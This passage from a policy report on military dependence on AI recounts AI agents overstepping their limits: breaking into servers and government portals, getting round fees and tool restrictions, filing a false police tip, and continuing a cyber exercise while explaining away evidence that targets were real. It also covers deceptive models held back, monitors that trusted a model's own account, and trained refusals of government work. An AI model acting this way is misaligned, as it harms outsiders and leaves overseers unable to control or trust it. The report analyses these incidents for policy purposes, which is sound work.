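Anthropic at first accepted that explanation and called the incidents closer to operational failures. It later replayed the episode from several points, each time making it clearer that the systems were real. Mythos 5 acknowledged more readily that it might do harm, but it stopped only when the evidence was beyond doubt. Anthropic now thinks the model interpreted evidence in whatever way justified continuing, and concedes that it should not have relied so heavily on the model's own account. The company needed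 weeks to correct its first reading, even though it had full records and could examine the model's internal workings.

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, had a similar experience with the same model, Mythos 5, when it gave the model a simulated network to break into. The institute left the internet connected on purpose, as was its practice then. The model took actions beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). All the runs used the same model, but about four-fifths passed without such an incident, so an office that had tried it two or three times could easily have seen nothing wrong.

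The institute's test is also the closest public example of a state's own model harming outsiders. The institute was studying the model and didn't depend on it, but its staff were government employees, and none of them had asked the model to do what it did.

Cyber exercises invite aggressive behaviour, so Anthropic went on to search records of more ordinary work. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on October 9, sorts what it found into four groups:

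- running commands on someone else's server by exploiting a software flaw
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- getting round a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee
- using link-shortening services to get round limits on a web-browsing tool

Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies, and Anthropic briefed the White House. In one case, Mythos 5 took data from a state agency's database without paying the fee while helping a researcher with a statistics project. Anthropic calls most of this conduct "persistence", meaning that the model works around an obstacle when it should stop.

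The false police tip is harder to classify. On July 18 Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, was inventing and performing sample tasks on random web pages. It reached a Philadelphia police form about an unsolved murder and wrote that it might have seen someone matching the description, although the page gave none. Anthropic had banned certain actions but not submitting forms. The company thinks the model was only producing example content, which makes the incident closer to an error than a workaround. Police found the tip marked as spam, and nobody had investigated it, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

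OpenAI's models have also entered government systems. On June 18, an agent researching public spending on medicines during internal work at the company broke into a portal run by Services Australia (TechSpot, *OpenAI's AI agent breached an Australian government system*, 2026). This is thought to be the first time an AI agent has hacked a government system on its own (Hashim, *Hacking is the least worrying part of OpenAI’s Australia incident*, 2026). The agent saw unpublished data, but nothing especially sensitive. OpenAI apologised for responding badly (Smalley and Greig, *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*, 2026). Days later, it disclosed an intrusion into another Australian agency (ABC News, *OpenAI reveals another hack into a government agency in Australia*, 2026).

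Australia is an American ally, and the agent belonged to a private company. If a rival found an American military agent inside its health system, the rival would have little reason to believe that nobody had ordered the intrusion, so even misconduct that did almost no damage could start a crisis between the two states.

### Models that developers have held back

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October 2026, because the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. The problems included more deception and difficulty keeping to authorised tasks, according to a Wall Street Journal account summarised in Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026). OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

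OpenAI supplies the Pentagon, so its decision to postpone the model presumably kept it from military users too. The postponement is evidence that testing can catch a badly behaved model. But the military relied on a company to postpone its own product, and a company with less money or a closer competitor might have released it. OpenAI has made other decisions of this kind against its commercial interest. A letter from the Office of Representative Casar, a Democratic congressman, notes that the company quarantined the research model at the centre of an earlier incident and held back its largest planned training run.

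Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026) that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer think their companies' strongest internal models can be released safely. Both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones and have found these models hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders expect to solve the problem, while others want training to stop.

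These reports describe what employees believe and include no test results that outsiders could check. Still, the employees know more about the unreleased models than almost anyone else, and their employers would gain from selling those models. If the companies withhold their best models, governments will lead only with the models their suppliers are willing to release. A government that pressed for the stronger models in order to stay ahead would take on a risk that the developers had declined.

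A similar concern exists in China. In November 2026 Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, published the essay *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, which warned that frontier models already show signs of slipping out of human control and that runaway progress in AI could endanger human survival. According to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence*, Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, knew of no stronger language on the subject in such an authoritative outlet. Qiushi tells officials what the party considers important, so the essay is good evidence that the leadership tolerates this worry and perhaps shares it, but it doesn't show that the People's Liberation Army has slowed its adoption of AI.

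### Doubts about the evidence

Sceptics object that researchers have reported bad behaviour that their own tests were designed to provoke. In the blackmail scenario, a model had a secret it could use, faced a threat and had very little time. In the cyber exercises, models were told to attack and wrongly assured that nothing was real. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts* makes this point about the September review, noting that no model had decided to break out of its test. A commentator writing for O'Reilly after the first blackmail experiments believed that nobody had seen such behaviour outside research.

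That was a fair summary of the evidence in 2025, and it may still be fair for blackmail. It no longer holds for workarounds, which occurred in the 2026 incidents during routine tasks such as collecting statistics. The false assurance about the internet also doesn't fully explain what Mythos 5 did, since the model carried on when researchers made the truth clearer. People in real offices also give models misleading information. An officer may be wrong about which network a system can reach, as Anthropic and its partner were.

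The sceptics' case is stronger on hidden aims. Anthropic ran an automated search of about 481 million records and found no other break-in as serious as the four it already knew about. In the cases it studied closely, it found no goals beyond the assigned task, no coordination between copies of the model and no attempt to evade oversight. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of the company's published findings on Mythos Preview, reports similar results from monitoring. Fewer than 0.01 percent of the model's responses involved getting round a restriction, and the monitors found no long-term strategic deception. Anthropic (2025) also argued that its summer 2025 models posed no significant risk of sabotage.

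Those results are reassuring about present models, but they come mostly from the developer, which has begun to address this by giving METR, a nonprofit evaluator, wide access to its records and staff. Another limitation is that a search can find only what its designers know to look for. One of Anthropic's newer monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it relied on the model's statement that the environment was a simulation.

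Low rates can also produce many incidents across a large organisation. If half a million people each received ten responses a day from a model, a rate of 0.01 percent would mean 500 workarounds a day. The true number might be far lower, because 0.01 percent is an upper limit for a different model doing different work. Most workarounds would be trivial, but someone would have to find the few that were serious.

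So far the recorded harm is small. Anthropic says the cases in its October report had "minimal real-world impact", and the Australian agent saw no medical records. But detection was slow. On September 28, Anthropic discovered the false police tip, 72 days after the model sent it, and Australian officials learned of the June break-in almost three months later. A fault that took as long to find could have affected the whole 38-day campaign in Iran.

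The last objection is that military models are more tightly controlled than the ones in these incidents. Many run on isolated networks, with narrow permissions and a person who approves any strike. Anthropic's released products also have safeguards that the test models lacked, and the company found that Fable 5's safeguards would have blocked the three main break-ins. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the company describes another system, which stops a model in real time if it tries to leave its test environment.

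Isolating the network would have prevented every incident that involved the open internet. It would not prevent altered records or biased advice inside the network, and it would keep out the developer, whose staff found most of the problems described here. Anthropic considers the worst behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, when nobody has told Claude to carry out a cyberattack, but a military cyber unit may give Claude that instruction and want the usual safeguards removed.

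Human approval is a barrier if people have time to think. The roughly 1,000 targets that Claude helped to generate on the first day in Iran amount to one every 86 seconds. Many officers presumably shared the work, and public accounts do not show how long each spent on a target. An officer who had a minute or two could catch an obvious mistake but would have little chance of noticing that a model had quietly favoured some targets over others.

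## Whether rivals have exploited earlier technological dependence

Misbehaving AI models are a new problem, but armed forces have long relied on other technology that an enemy could attack. Schneider's paradox predicts that rivals will attack the technology an advanced force depends on, and that the prospect of such attacks will push both sides towards striking first. The first prediction could be true without the second, because rivals might constantly exploit a dependence in peacetime, or in wars that began for other reasons, without ever starting a war because of it.

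### Satellite-guided weapons in Ukraine

Many American precision weapons steer by signals from Global Positioning System (GPS) satellites. These signals are faint by the time they reach the ground, so a jammer can drown them out with a stronger signal. A weapon that loses the GPS signals has to estimate its position from its own movements, and the error grows as it flies.

The Excalibur artillery shell is the best-documented case. In 2014 the Pentagon's weapons-testing office, DOT&E, put its reliability at 97 percent and described it as accurate to within 10 metres. Ukrainian researchers later studied nearly 3,000 of the shells fired between December 2022 and August 2023. Online.UA's *Russia's army adaptes to Western weapons on battlefield in Ukraine* reports that confirmed hits fell from a high of 55 percent to 7 percent in July 2023. That drop raised the number of shells needed for each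 confirmed hit from about two to about fourteen.

The true decline may have been smaller. Crews fired far fewer shells late in the study, and nobody saw where many of them landed, according to a Washington Post investigation reprinted in the Sun Journal. But the results were poor enough that crews stopped using Excalibur, which also took longer to prepare than an ordinary shell, and the United States stopped sending it.

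Guided bombs recovered better. Ukraine received JDAMs, kits that turn ordinary bombs into guided ones, in February 2023. Within weeks, some were missing by 20 metres to more than a kilometre. *Jamming JDAM*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, cites leaked American documents that also linked the misses to Russian jamming. The manufacturer delivered a more resistant version in May, but Russia added jammers, and the hit rate fell to its lowest point in July. The rate still exceeded 60 percent for much of the year.

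Jamming had little effect on some weapons. Nearly 90 percent of GBU-39 small bombs dropped from aircraft hit their targets, and Britain's Storm Shadow missile resisted jamming because it has two other ways to navigate, including a stored map of the terrain. Ukrainian officials expected the weapons that still worked to lose effectiveness within a year.

The Post called jamming a key reason why Russia had regained the initiative by 2024. Ukraine was also short of soldiers and ammunition, so it is hard to say how much jamming contributed. In Schneider's terms, Ukraine's artillery was enabled by Excalibur, not dependent on it. Its crews still had ordinary shells and knew how to use them, so they lost an advantage but could keep fighting.

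### Attacks timed to a military operation

In September 2007 Israeli aircraft bombed a suspected nuclear reactor in Syria, and Syrian air defences did not react. CNAS reported that Israel had "perhaps" used a cyberattack to shut them down first. Jamming could also explain why they did not react, and Israel has never said how its aircraft got past them. If Israel did use a cyberattack, it needed to disable the radars for only part of one night.

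The attack on Viasat, an American satellite company, is much better documented. Ukraine's army and police used its KA-SAT internet service. On February 24, 2022, about an hour before Russian troops crossed the border, hackers used a badly configured remote-access system to reach the part of the network that managed customers' modems. They then sent thousands of modems a command that overwrote their memory, according to Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022). The United States, Britain and the European Union blamed Russia.

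Several thousand customers in Ukraine and tens of thousands elsewhere in Europe lost their connection. In Germany, a wind-turbine company lost remote contact with about 5,800 turbines. Viasat stabilised the network within days, but many modems needed replacing. A month later, it had shipped nearly 30,000 new ones.

Accounts of the military damage changed. Victor Zhora, a senior Ukrainian cybersecurity official, spoke in March 2022 of a "really huge loss in communications" at the start of the war, but in September he told the journalist Kim Zetter that people had misunderstood him. The army communicated mainly by landline, which still worked, and used satellites as a backup. Starlink terminals began to arrive within days. Russia had chosen a useful target and an ideal moment, but its forces failed to take Kyiv.

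### SolarWinds and NotPetya

Russian intelligence has also reached its targets through software they trusted. In 2020 its hackers hid a backdoor in updates to Orion, network-monitoring software from the American company SolarWinds. About 18,000 customers installed a tainted update. The hackers went further into only a small share of those customers' networks, including those of nine US federal agencies and about 100 companies, by the White House's count.

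The computers kept working, which is partly why nobody noticed for months. The government lost secrecy because the hackers could read officials' email. In December 2020 FireEye, a private security company that was also a victim, found the backdoor. The government's cybersecurity agency then ordered civilian agencies to disconnect Orion, so they also lost a tool for monitoring their own networks. The cybersecurity agency's acting head thought full recovery could take up to 18 months. Washington responded with sanctions and expelled ten Russian diplomats.

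In *Ten Years In* (2020), a US Naval War College collection, the editors Schneider, Goldman and Warner write that China and Russia use cyberspace to weaken the sources of American power without armed conflict. US Cyber Command helped to produce the book and had an interest in the argument, but the SolarWinds breach fits it well, since a rival that can read an opponent's files has good reason not to break the system that holds them.

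In June 2017 Russian military intelligence released NotPetya, malware designed to destroy data, through an update to M.E.Doc, accounting software that most Ukrainian businesses used to file taxes. It spread between computers automatically, partly by using a hacking tool that unknown people had stolen from the US National Security Agency and published. The agency's lead in finding software flaws had thus helped Russia carry out an attack that harmed American companies, among others.

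The NotPetya malware disabled Ukrainian banks, ministries and hospitals, then spread to companies around the world. *The Untold Story of NotPetya* (Greenberg, 2018) reports a White House estimate of $10 billion in damage. The Danish shipping company Maersk took about ten days to rebuild 4,000 servers and 45,000 computers. It could do so only because a power cut in Ghana had kept one copy of a vital directory offline. Meanwhile, staff booked cargo by hand and through private messaging accounts, and shipping volume fell by only about 20 percent. Despite the economic damage, the attack did not noticeably change the war in eastern Ukraine.

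### Data centres in the Iran war

On March 1, 2026, the day after American and Israeli forces began bombing Iran, Iranian Shahed drones hit two Amazon Web Services data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and another drone strike damaged a third site in Bahrain. American and Israeli forces reportedly bombed at least two data centres in Tehran on March 5 (Hickey, Glick and colleagues, 2026, *In the Line of Fire*). *Why Data Centers Have Become Military Targets* (Hall, 2026) also reports attacks on data centres in Russia and Ukraine.

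Cloud companies guard against accidents by dividing each region into separate sites, called zones, that can take over for one another after a fire or power cut. Iran's drones knocked out two of the three zones in the Emirates at the same time, so the standard backup plans failed, according to TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*. Customers lost access to banking, payment and delivery services, and the sites were still not working normally on March 11.

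At least one government lost services too. AFP's *Amazon's cloud arm says Bahrain service disrupted after drone attacks* (2026) reports that journalists found Bahrain's portal for official procedures unavailable after another disruption in March. In a 2025 blog post, Amazon said that more than 85 percent of the Bahraini government's workload ran in the cloud. In September, Amazon told customers that it could not restore data held only in Bahrain or only in one of the Emirati zones. According to Tangermann's *Iran Drone Strikes on Amazon Data Centers Are Permanently Deleting Customer Data* (2026), the company admitted that the damage "exceeded what our regional and multi-AZ services are designed to withstand". Customers with copies in another region could recover their data. Amazon did not say whether every Bahraini ministry had kept such a copy.

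The effect on military users is unknown. Amazon did not answer a reporter who asked whether the sites had handled American military work, and the Pentagon did not immediately comment, according to DefenseScoop's *Commercial data centers emerge as targets in modern warfare*. American rules normally require cloud companies to keep Pentagon data in the United States or on the department's own premises. The damaged sites are therefore unlikely to have held the most sensitive material, according to Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*.

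Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* (2026) goes further and argues that the cloud behind Gulf banking was also processing targeting data. It cites American forces' use of Claude in the campaign and the fact that Claude runs on Amazon's cloud. This links Amazon to the war, but not any particular data center. American forces kept bombing despite the attacks on the data centers, so any loss they suffered was not enough to stop the campaign.

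Iran probably didn't know what was inside the buildings either. RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* argues that Iran could have had little confidence that the strikes would weaken any military, and suggests other motives, such as frightening investors away from the Gulf and disrupting daily life. But Iran hit the Bahrain site again in July and said it did so because Amazon provides cloud services for American military intelligence, according to Egypt Independent's *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026). A company's contracts with a leading state's military can make its buildings a target even if those buildings do no military work. In this case, America's allies suffered much of the harm from American reliance on Amazon.

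The risk to military AI could grow if armed forces move computing closer to the fighting, within range of enemy drones. Just Security's analysts expect militaries to use regional sites more for running AI than for storing data, because distant sites take longer to return answers.

Rivals also want the data in an American military cloud. On November 27, 2026, Stone and Satter reported in *Hackers breach US Air Force flagship Cloud One computing platform* that a breach could expose large amounts of tactical, personnel and logistics data. Such theft resembles the SolarWinds breach more than the strikes in the Gulf.

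### Chinese plans for attacking information systems

Chinese military writing makes an opponent's information systems a central target. *Systems Confrontation and System Destruction Warfare* (Engstrom, 2018), a study for the American research organisation RAND, draws on publications by the People's Liberation Army. These publications describe modern war as a contest between whole systems of sensors, commanders, weapons and supply, in which a force can win by paralysing the other system without destroying every unit in it.

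Engstrom identifies four things that these writers want to attack:

- the flow of information, by jamming or cutting the links between units
- essential parts of the system, such as command posts and sensors
- the structure that connects those parts
- the tempo at which the enemy observes, decides and acts

An AI-enabled targeting system could matter to all four. A successful attack on Maven, for example, would slow the tempo even if every missile launcher survived.

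The Pentagon's 2023 report to Congress on China's military describes a newer concept, multi-domain precision warfare. China would use big data and AI to quickly find weak points in the American system, then strike them with whichever forces could reach them. China would therefore come to depend on its own AI and data links, which American forces could attack in the same way.

There is less evidence about attacks on AI itself. Kania (2017), in *Battlefield Singularity*, expected the People's Liberation Army (PLA) to look for ways to counter American military AI. Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy (2021), in *Harnessed Lightning*, examined about 350 of the PLA's AI-related equipment contracts from 2020. They found purchases for information and electronic warfare, along with many for drones, logistics and intelligence analysis. This is evidence that the PLA bought tools that could disrupt an opponent's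 sensors and networks, but not that it can disable a particular model.

These writings are good evidence of what Chinese officers study and would like to do, but weaker evidence of what would work, because China has not fought a major war since 1979. They also do not commit China to starting a war, since the same attacks would be useful in a war that had already begun.

### How much cyberattacks have mattered in battle

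Studies of real wars have found that cyberattacks had little effect on the fighting. *Invisible Digital Front* (Kostyuk and Zhukov, 2019) compared 1,841 cyberattacks with more than 26,000 violent events in Ukraine between 2014 and 2016. It found that fighting did not rise or fall in any regular way after cyberattacks, as it should have if hackers had been helping troops. The hackers seemed to be running a separate contest, mostly responding to one another poorly or not at all.

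The full-scale invasion of Ukraine was a harder test because Russia had years to prepare. In *Russia's Wartime Cyber Operations in Ukraine*, Bateman (2022) concluded that destructive cyberattacks may have helped Russia modestly in the first weeks, especially the attack on Viasat, but did negligible damage after that. He thought spying had probably been more useful.

In *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021), Maschmeyer argues that hackers struggle to make an attack fast, powerful and well controlled all at once, because they have to find a flaw, get in and remain hidden. NotPetya was powerful, but it escaped its makers' control and even reached Russian companies. Hackers who need months to prepare also can't easily switch targets when a battle takes an unexpected turn.

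This research does not rule out Schneider's prediction. It mostly concerns cyberattacks, whereas Russia jammed GPS by radio and Iran attacked buildings with drones. Ukraine's forces in 2014 also used much less software than American forces do now, so hackers had less to disrupt. The studies still give reason to doubt that cyberattacks alone could disable a large military on a chosen day.

Wargames test the link to war more directly. The nuclear crisis games in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, which had 580 players, also varied whether a team's own command system was open to attack. Teams with a vulnerable system showed no immediate tendency to use nuclear weapons first. But some planned to automate launches or let lower-ranking commanders order them, which would make an accidental war more likely.

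In an earlier review of Naval War College games played from 2011 to 2016, Schneider found that players usually held back from cyberattacks until conventional fighting had started because they feared making the crisis worse. The games had no real stakes, but if vulnerability created a strong urge to strike first, some sign of it should have appeared, since players had ample opportunity to attack early.

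### Exploitation without war

The cases strongly support the claim that rivals exploit technological dependence. Russia jammed the signal that guided Ukraine's best weapons, disabled a satellite network as its invasion began, and used trusted software updates for both theft and destruction. *1+1 ≠ 2*, an essay on the limits of digital warfare, observes that both sides in Ukraine have tried to deny each other such advantages. The sample is biased, since failed or abandoned attacks rarely become public. Even so, the successful attacks are too varied for a leading state to assume that rivals will not target its tools.

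None of the cases supports the claim that dependence causes war. Ukraine's use of Viasat was not why Russia invaded, and Russia was the stronger side, whereas Schneider expected the weaker side to gain most from a first strike. NotPetya came three years into a conflict. SolarWinds led to sanctions rather than war. Iran better fits Schneider's weaker side, but it attacked data centres only after the United States and Israel had begun bombing. Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor is still the closest historical example, but its causes went well beyond oil.

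Attacks on shared technology might still widen a war. *Clouds of war*, from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), warns that strikes on data centres can widen the area of a conflict and add to escalation. Iran's strikes harmed companies and governments that had not joined the American campaign. A doctoral researcher writing for Georgia Tech doubts that the strikes mark a significant change in warfare, though he accepts that governments must now treat data centres as targets.

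It is only modestly reassuring that dependence has not caused a war. Such a war would be rare even if Schneider were right, because she expects the danger to appear in a severe crisis between powerful states, and few of those have occurred since armies came to rely on computers. Also, no force in these cases had clearly given up its older methods.

### How far AI models resemble the earlier cases

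Each of the earlier attacks has a rough equivalent for a military that relies on AI models, but each comparison fails at a different point.

| Earlier attack | Equivalent for an AI model | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| GPS jamming | False or degraded data from sensors | Observers can often see a shell miss, but a wrong answer may look sound |
| Viasat | Hackers lock users out through the system that manages access | Viasat had to ship new modems, while engineers can reload a model from a copy |
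| SolarWinds | A hidden change in an update | Experts could find the backdoor in Orion's code, but they can't read a model's weights in the same way |
| NotPetya | One fault disables many offices | The malware spread by itself, while a faulty model goes only where people install it |
| Gulf data centres | Loss of the computers that run the model | Little difference, though spare chips elsewhere would shorten the outage |

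Dependence on AI most resembles earlier technological dependence in its reliance on computers and updates. Models need data centres, as banks do, and the Pentagon wants new versions often. Updates can also cause harm without an attack, as a faulty one from the security company CrowdStrike did in 2024.

GPS jamming is a poorer guide to how an enemy would disable a model. GPS receivers need a signal from outside, so an enemy can interfere with them from a distance. A model on an isolated network needs no such signal and would keep running despite jamming, although the enemy could still falsify the reports and images it uses.

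The speed at which a force adapts may be a better comparison for AI. American engineers improved the JDAM in about three months because Ukrainian crews could see the misses and report them. When a model runs on a classified network, the military has to notice the fault, work out its cause and decide how much to tell the company. An enemy that had found a way to deceive the model might keep exploiting it during that time.

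A force with no fallback could be without its systems for much of a campaign. Maersk needed about ten days to rebuild its computers, Viasat's customers waited weeks for modems, and some of Amazon's customers will never get their data back. Of these, only Maersk's recovery would have fitted comfortably into the 38-day campaign in Iran. In most of the cases, people kept working because they still had something older or simpler to use, such as ordinary shells, landlines or manual cargo bookings.

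## Whether a supplier can withdraw or alter a model the military relies on

In 2026 American forces had to give up a model they relied on, without any enemy interference. The Pentagon ordered its offices to remove Claude, the only frontier model on its classified networks, after a dispute over contract terms with its American supplier, Anthropic. Anthropic sued, and the lawsuits produced unusually detailed evidence about what a developer can do to a model the military is already running.

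### From approved supplier to security risk

According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon had access to Claude Gov, a version for national security users, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. The Pentagon's security agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months before clearing it to support top-secret work. Until March 2, 2026, nobody at the Pentagon had recorded any concern that Anthropic might endanger the Pentagon's supply chain.

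Throughout this period, Anthropic's terms for military users banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose targets and fire without a person making the decision. The terms allowed many other uses, including offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis. In autumn 2025, during talks about putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two bans.

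Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued partly on practical grounds that Claude was not yet reliable enough to run weapons by itself and that existing law did not account for what AI could do with data about Americans. Pentagon officials replied that the armed forces, not a company, should decide how to conduct lawful operations.

On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave him until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the new terms. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from military work. Alternatively, he might obtain Claude without the restrictions by using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply it. The two threats were hard to reconcile because they implied that Claude was both a danger and essential to the country.

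Amodei refused on February 26. The next afternoon, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation. He also forbade military contractors to do any business with Anthropic. Government lawyers later conceded that this order had no basis in statute.

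American forces began bombing Iran the following day. Central Command was relying on Claude to help generate targets. The president had just banned Claude, but the phase-out period allowed Central Command to keep using it.

Hegseth signed the formal designation on March 3 under two statutes. Later that week, the Pentagon's chief information officer gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

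### What Anthropic could do to a model in use

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, who was also negotiating with Anthropic, gave the reasons for the designation in a four-page memo. He wrote that the company might disable Claude or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations" if it believed users had crossed its red lines. He also feared "drift", in which Claude would get worse as Anthropic introduced new data. If he was right, a private company could have chosen when American targeting slowed down, the same power that makes a rival dangerous to a force that depends on AI.

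Anthropic's chief science officer and its head of public-sector work answered by describing how the military receives Claude. They said Anthropic delivers a finished model to the Pentagon or one of its main contractors, and then only responds to feedback and requests. The model's weights stay the same while people use it, so it cannot drift. Anthropic cannot open the deployed model, alter it, shut it down or see what users ask. Claude Gov includes a monitor that scores requests for risk, but it cannot intervene, and Anthropic cannot read the scores.

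To change how Claude behaves, Anthropic has to train a new model; it cannot patch the existing one the way a software company patches a program. The Pentagon and the cloud companies then test the new model on tasks like those it will do in practice, and the old one stays in place until they approve the replacement.

The government did not contest this account, and it gradually changed its argument. On March 17 Michael told the California court it was "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. A week later, he left that claim out of his next statement and discussed only the risk in new versions. In later filings, government lawyers wrote that access to a deployed model was "not DoW's true concern". They now feared that Anthropic might deliver a "poisoned" update. They also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other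 AI model whose inner workings are opaque.

Anthropic's account is probably right. The Pentagon had strong reason to contradict it and had access to the networks on which Claude ran, but offered no evidence against it. The Pentagon was also auditing Anthropic's software for malicious or accidental intrusions, and its lawyers did not claim that the audit had found any. Still, the evidence came from Anthropic's own executives, and a claim can be "undisputed" in a lawsuit without an independent engineer having checked the system.

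However, it applies only to models that run outside the developer's control. Anthropic could disable Mythos and Fable quickly in June because it still controlled the models that customers were using. The court's findings also concern only Anthropic, so they do not settle what Palantir, or a cloud company that hosts a military system, could switch off.

### What a developer still controls

A developer that cannot reach a model after deployment has still shaped it through training. Judge Gregory Katsas described Anthropic's training of Claude in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), a ruling by the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, in the company's second lawsuit. Anthropic has blocked Claude from certain tasks, such as making biological or nuclear weapons. It also trains Claude on a written "constitution" of broader principles, including weighing helpfulness against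 harm and respecting privacy and political freedom.

Katsas wrote that such restrictions had stopped Claude from doing tasks for government users "on more than one occasion". The California judgment describes one such case from 2025, when the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic then worked with its partners and the government to make the model usable for the agency's work. The judge found no sign that the agency suspected malice or was unhappy with how Anthropic resolved the problem.

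A refusal that comes from training differs from a remote off switch because it is present from the day the model arrives, and the company cannot introduce it on the night of an attack. Testers therefore have a chance to find it, and commanders can plan around it. But testers can try only the requests they think of, and an unfamiliar operation might provoke a refusal that nobody had seen. The military would then have trouble removing it, because changing a closed model normally requires the developer's help.

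It is unclear whether Anthropic trained its two contested bans into Claude Gov. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California called the Pentagon's usage policy "a purely contractual limit" that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing. The D.C. Circuit put more weight on the restrictions that Anthropic builds into its models. Both descriptions could be accurate, since Claude Gov might have no specific block on surveillance but still be less likely to carry out some surveillance tasks because of what it learned about privacy. No public test shows how it responds to such requests.

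Contract terms can also interfere with an operation without stopping the software from working. Michael said that at a meeting on December 4, 2025, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon to call them for permission if it needed an exception to one of the bans. A commander in a hurry would then have to wait for the company's answer or go ahead and risk breaking the contract. Michael described this as giving Anthropic a role in approving operations. The California judge found no evidence that the company had sought any such role beyond the usage policy.

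The two sides also disagreed about a real operation, the American capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on January 3, 2026. An Anthropic executive reportedly asked Palantir what part Claude had played, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Michael wrote that the question "raised material doubts" about whether Anthropic would disable its software. Anthropic thought there had been a misunderstanding. Before the designation, Amodei assured the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use, and Michael identified nothing Anthropic had done to prevent it.

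Richard Danzig warned that insecure systems could leave a country unwilling to act, and this episode is a small example of that danger. Claude did not fail, but an official who doubts that a model will work tomorrow may hesitate to base a plan on it, even if the doubt is unreasonable.

A developer's greatest remaining power is over the next version of its model, which it can decline to sell or train to behave differently. The appeals court treated this power as decisive. When Anthropic said it had no remote "kill switch", Katsas replied that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". Judge Rita Lin, who decided the California case, pointed out that the Pentagon controls when it installs a new model. It could therefore test a suspect version and reject it.

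Lin's answer deals with an altered version, as long as the tests detect the change. It does not help if the company stops supplying new versions, a possibility that NSPM-11 also leaves open. The old model would do the same work as before, but over months it would fall further behind the models rivals use, and its information about weapons and software would become more outdated unless users supplied updates.

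### Two statutes and two rulings

Two courts reviewed Hegseth's designation and reached opposite results. They were applying different statutes, which define a supply-chain risk in different words.

| | California district court, August 27 | D.C. Circuit, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
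| What that person might do | Sabotage, maliciously add functions or "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage, maliciously add functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Whether a bad motive is necessary | Yes | No |
| Whether the Pentagon punished Anthropic for its speech | Yes | No |
| When Anthropic should have had a chance to respond | Before the designation | Afterwards was enough |
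| Outcome | For Anthropic on most claims | For the Pentagon, by two votes to one |

Lin held that Congress had aimed section 3252 at hidden sabotage, especially by hostile foreigners. A supplier that argues openly about its contract is not an adversary in that sense. She found no "articulable basis" for suspecting that Anthropic would sabotage its own product, and thought the government's conduct showed that it did not really suspect this either. On March 4, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the contract, writing, "I think we are very close here." In April officials discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, and the National Security Agency reportedly began to use it.

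Lin also found that the Pentagon had broken its own rules. The rules require the under secretary responsible for intelligence to assess the risk, but Michael assessed it himself. Hegseth had to consider whether a milder measure would be enough, and Lin saw no sign that he had. Her judgment left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier through ordinary procurement.

The appeals court's majority, Katsas and Judge Neomi Rao, read the 2018 act much more broadly. According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), they took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging, operating or controlling, and "deny" to mean declining to grant or allow. On that reading, a company that trains a model to refuse some tasks manipulates the product to deny a function. The judges assumed that Anthropic had "noble intentions" but held that the definition "turns on what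 Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". They also accepted that Hegseth could make a clean break rather than examine each contractor's possible uses of Claude.

The majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the narrower statute, but the rulings conflict on free speech. Katsas and Rao held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, whereas Lin held that the Pentagon had punished the company for criticising it in public. Lin noted the government's argument that Anthropic might secretly alter a model whatever the contract allowed. If that was the government's real concern, signing the contract would not have resolved it.

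At the hearing in May, appeals judge Katsas said that Claude was "still unpredictable" and his colleague Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The same is true of ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok. Replacing Claude with one of them could remove the disputed contract terms, but not the risk that a model will do something its users did not expect.

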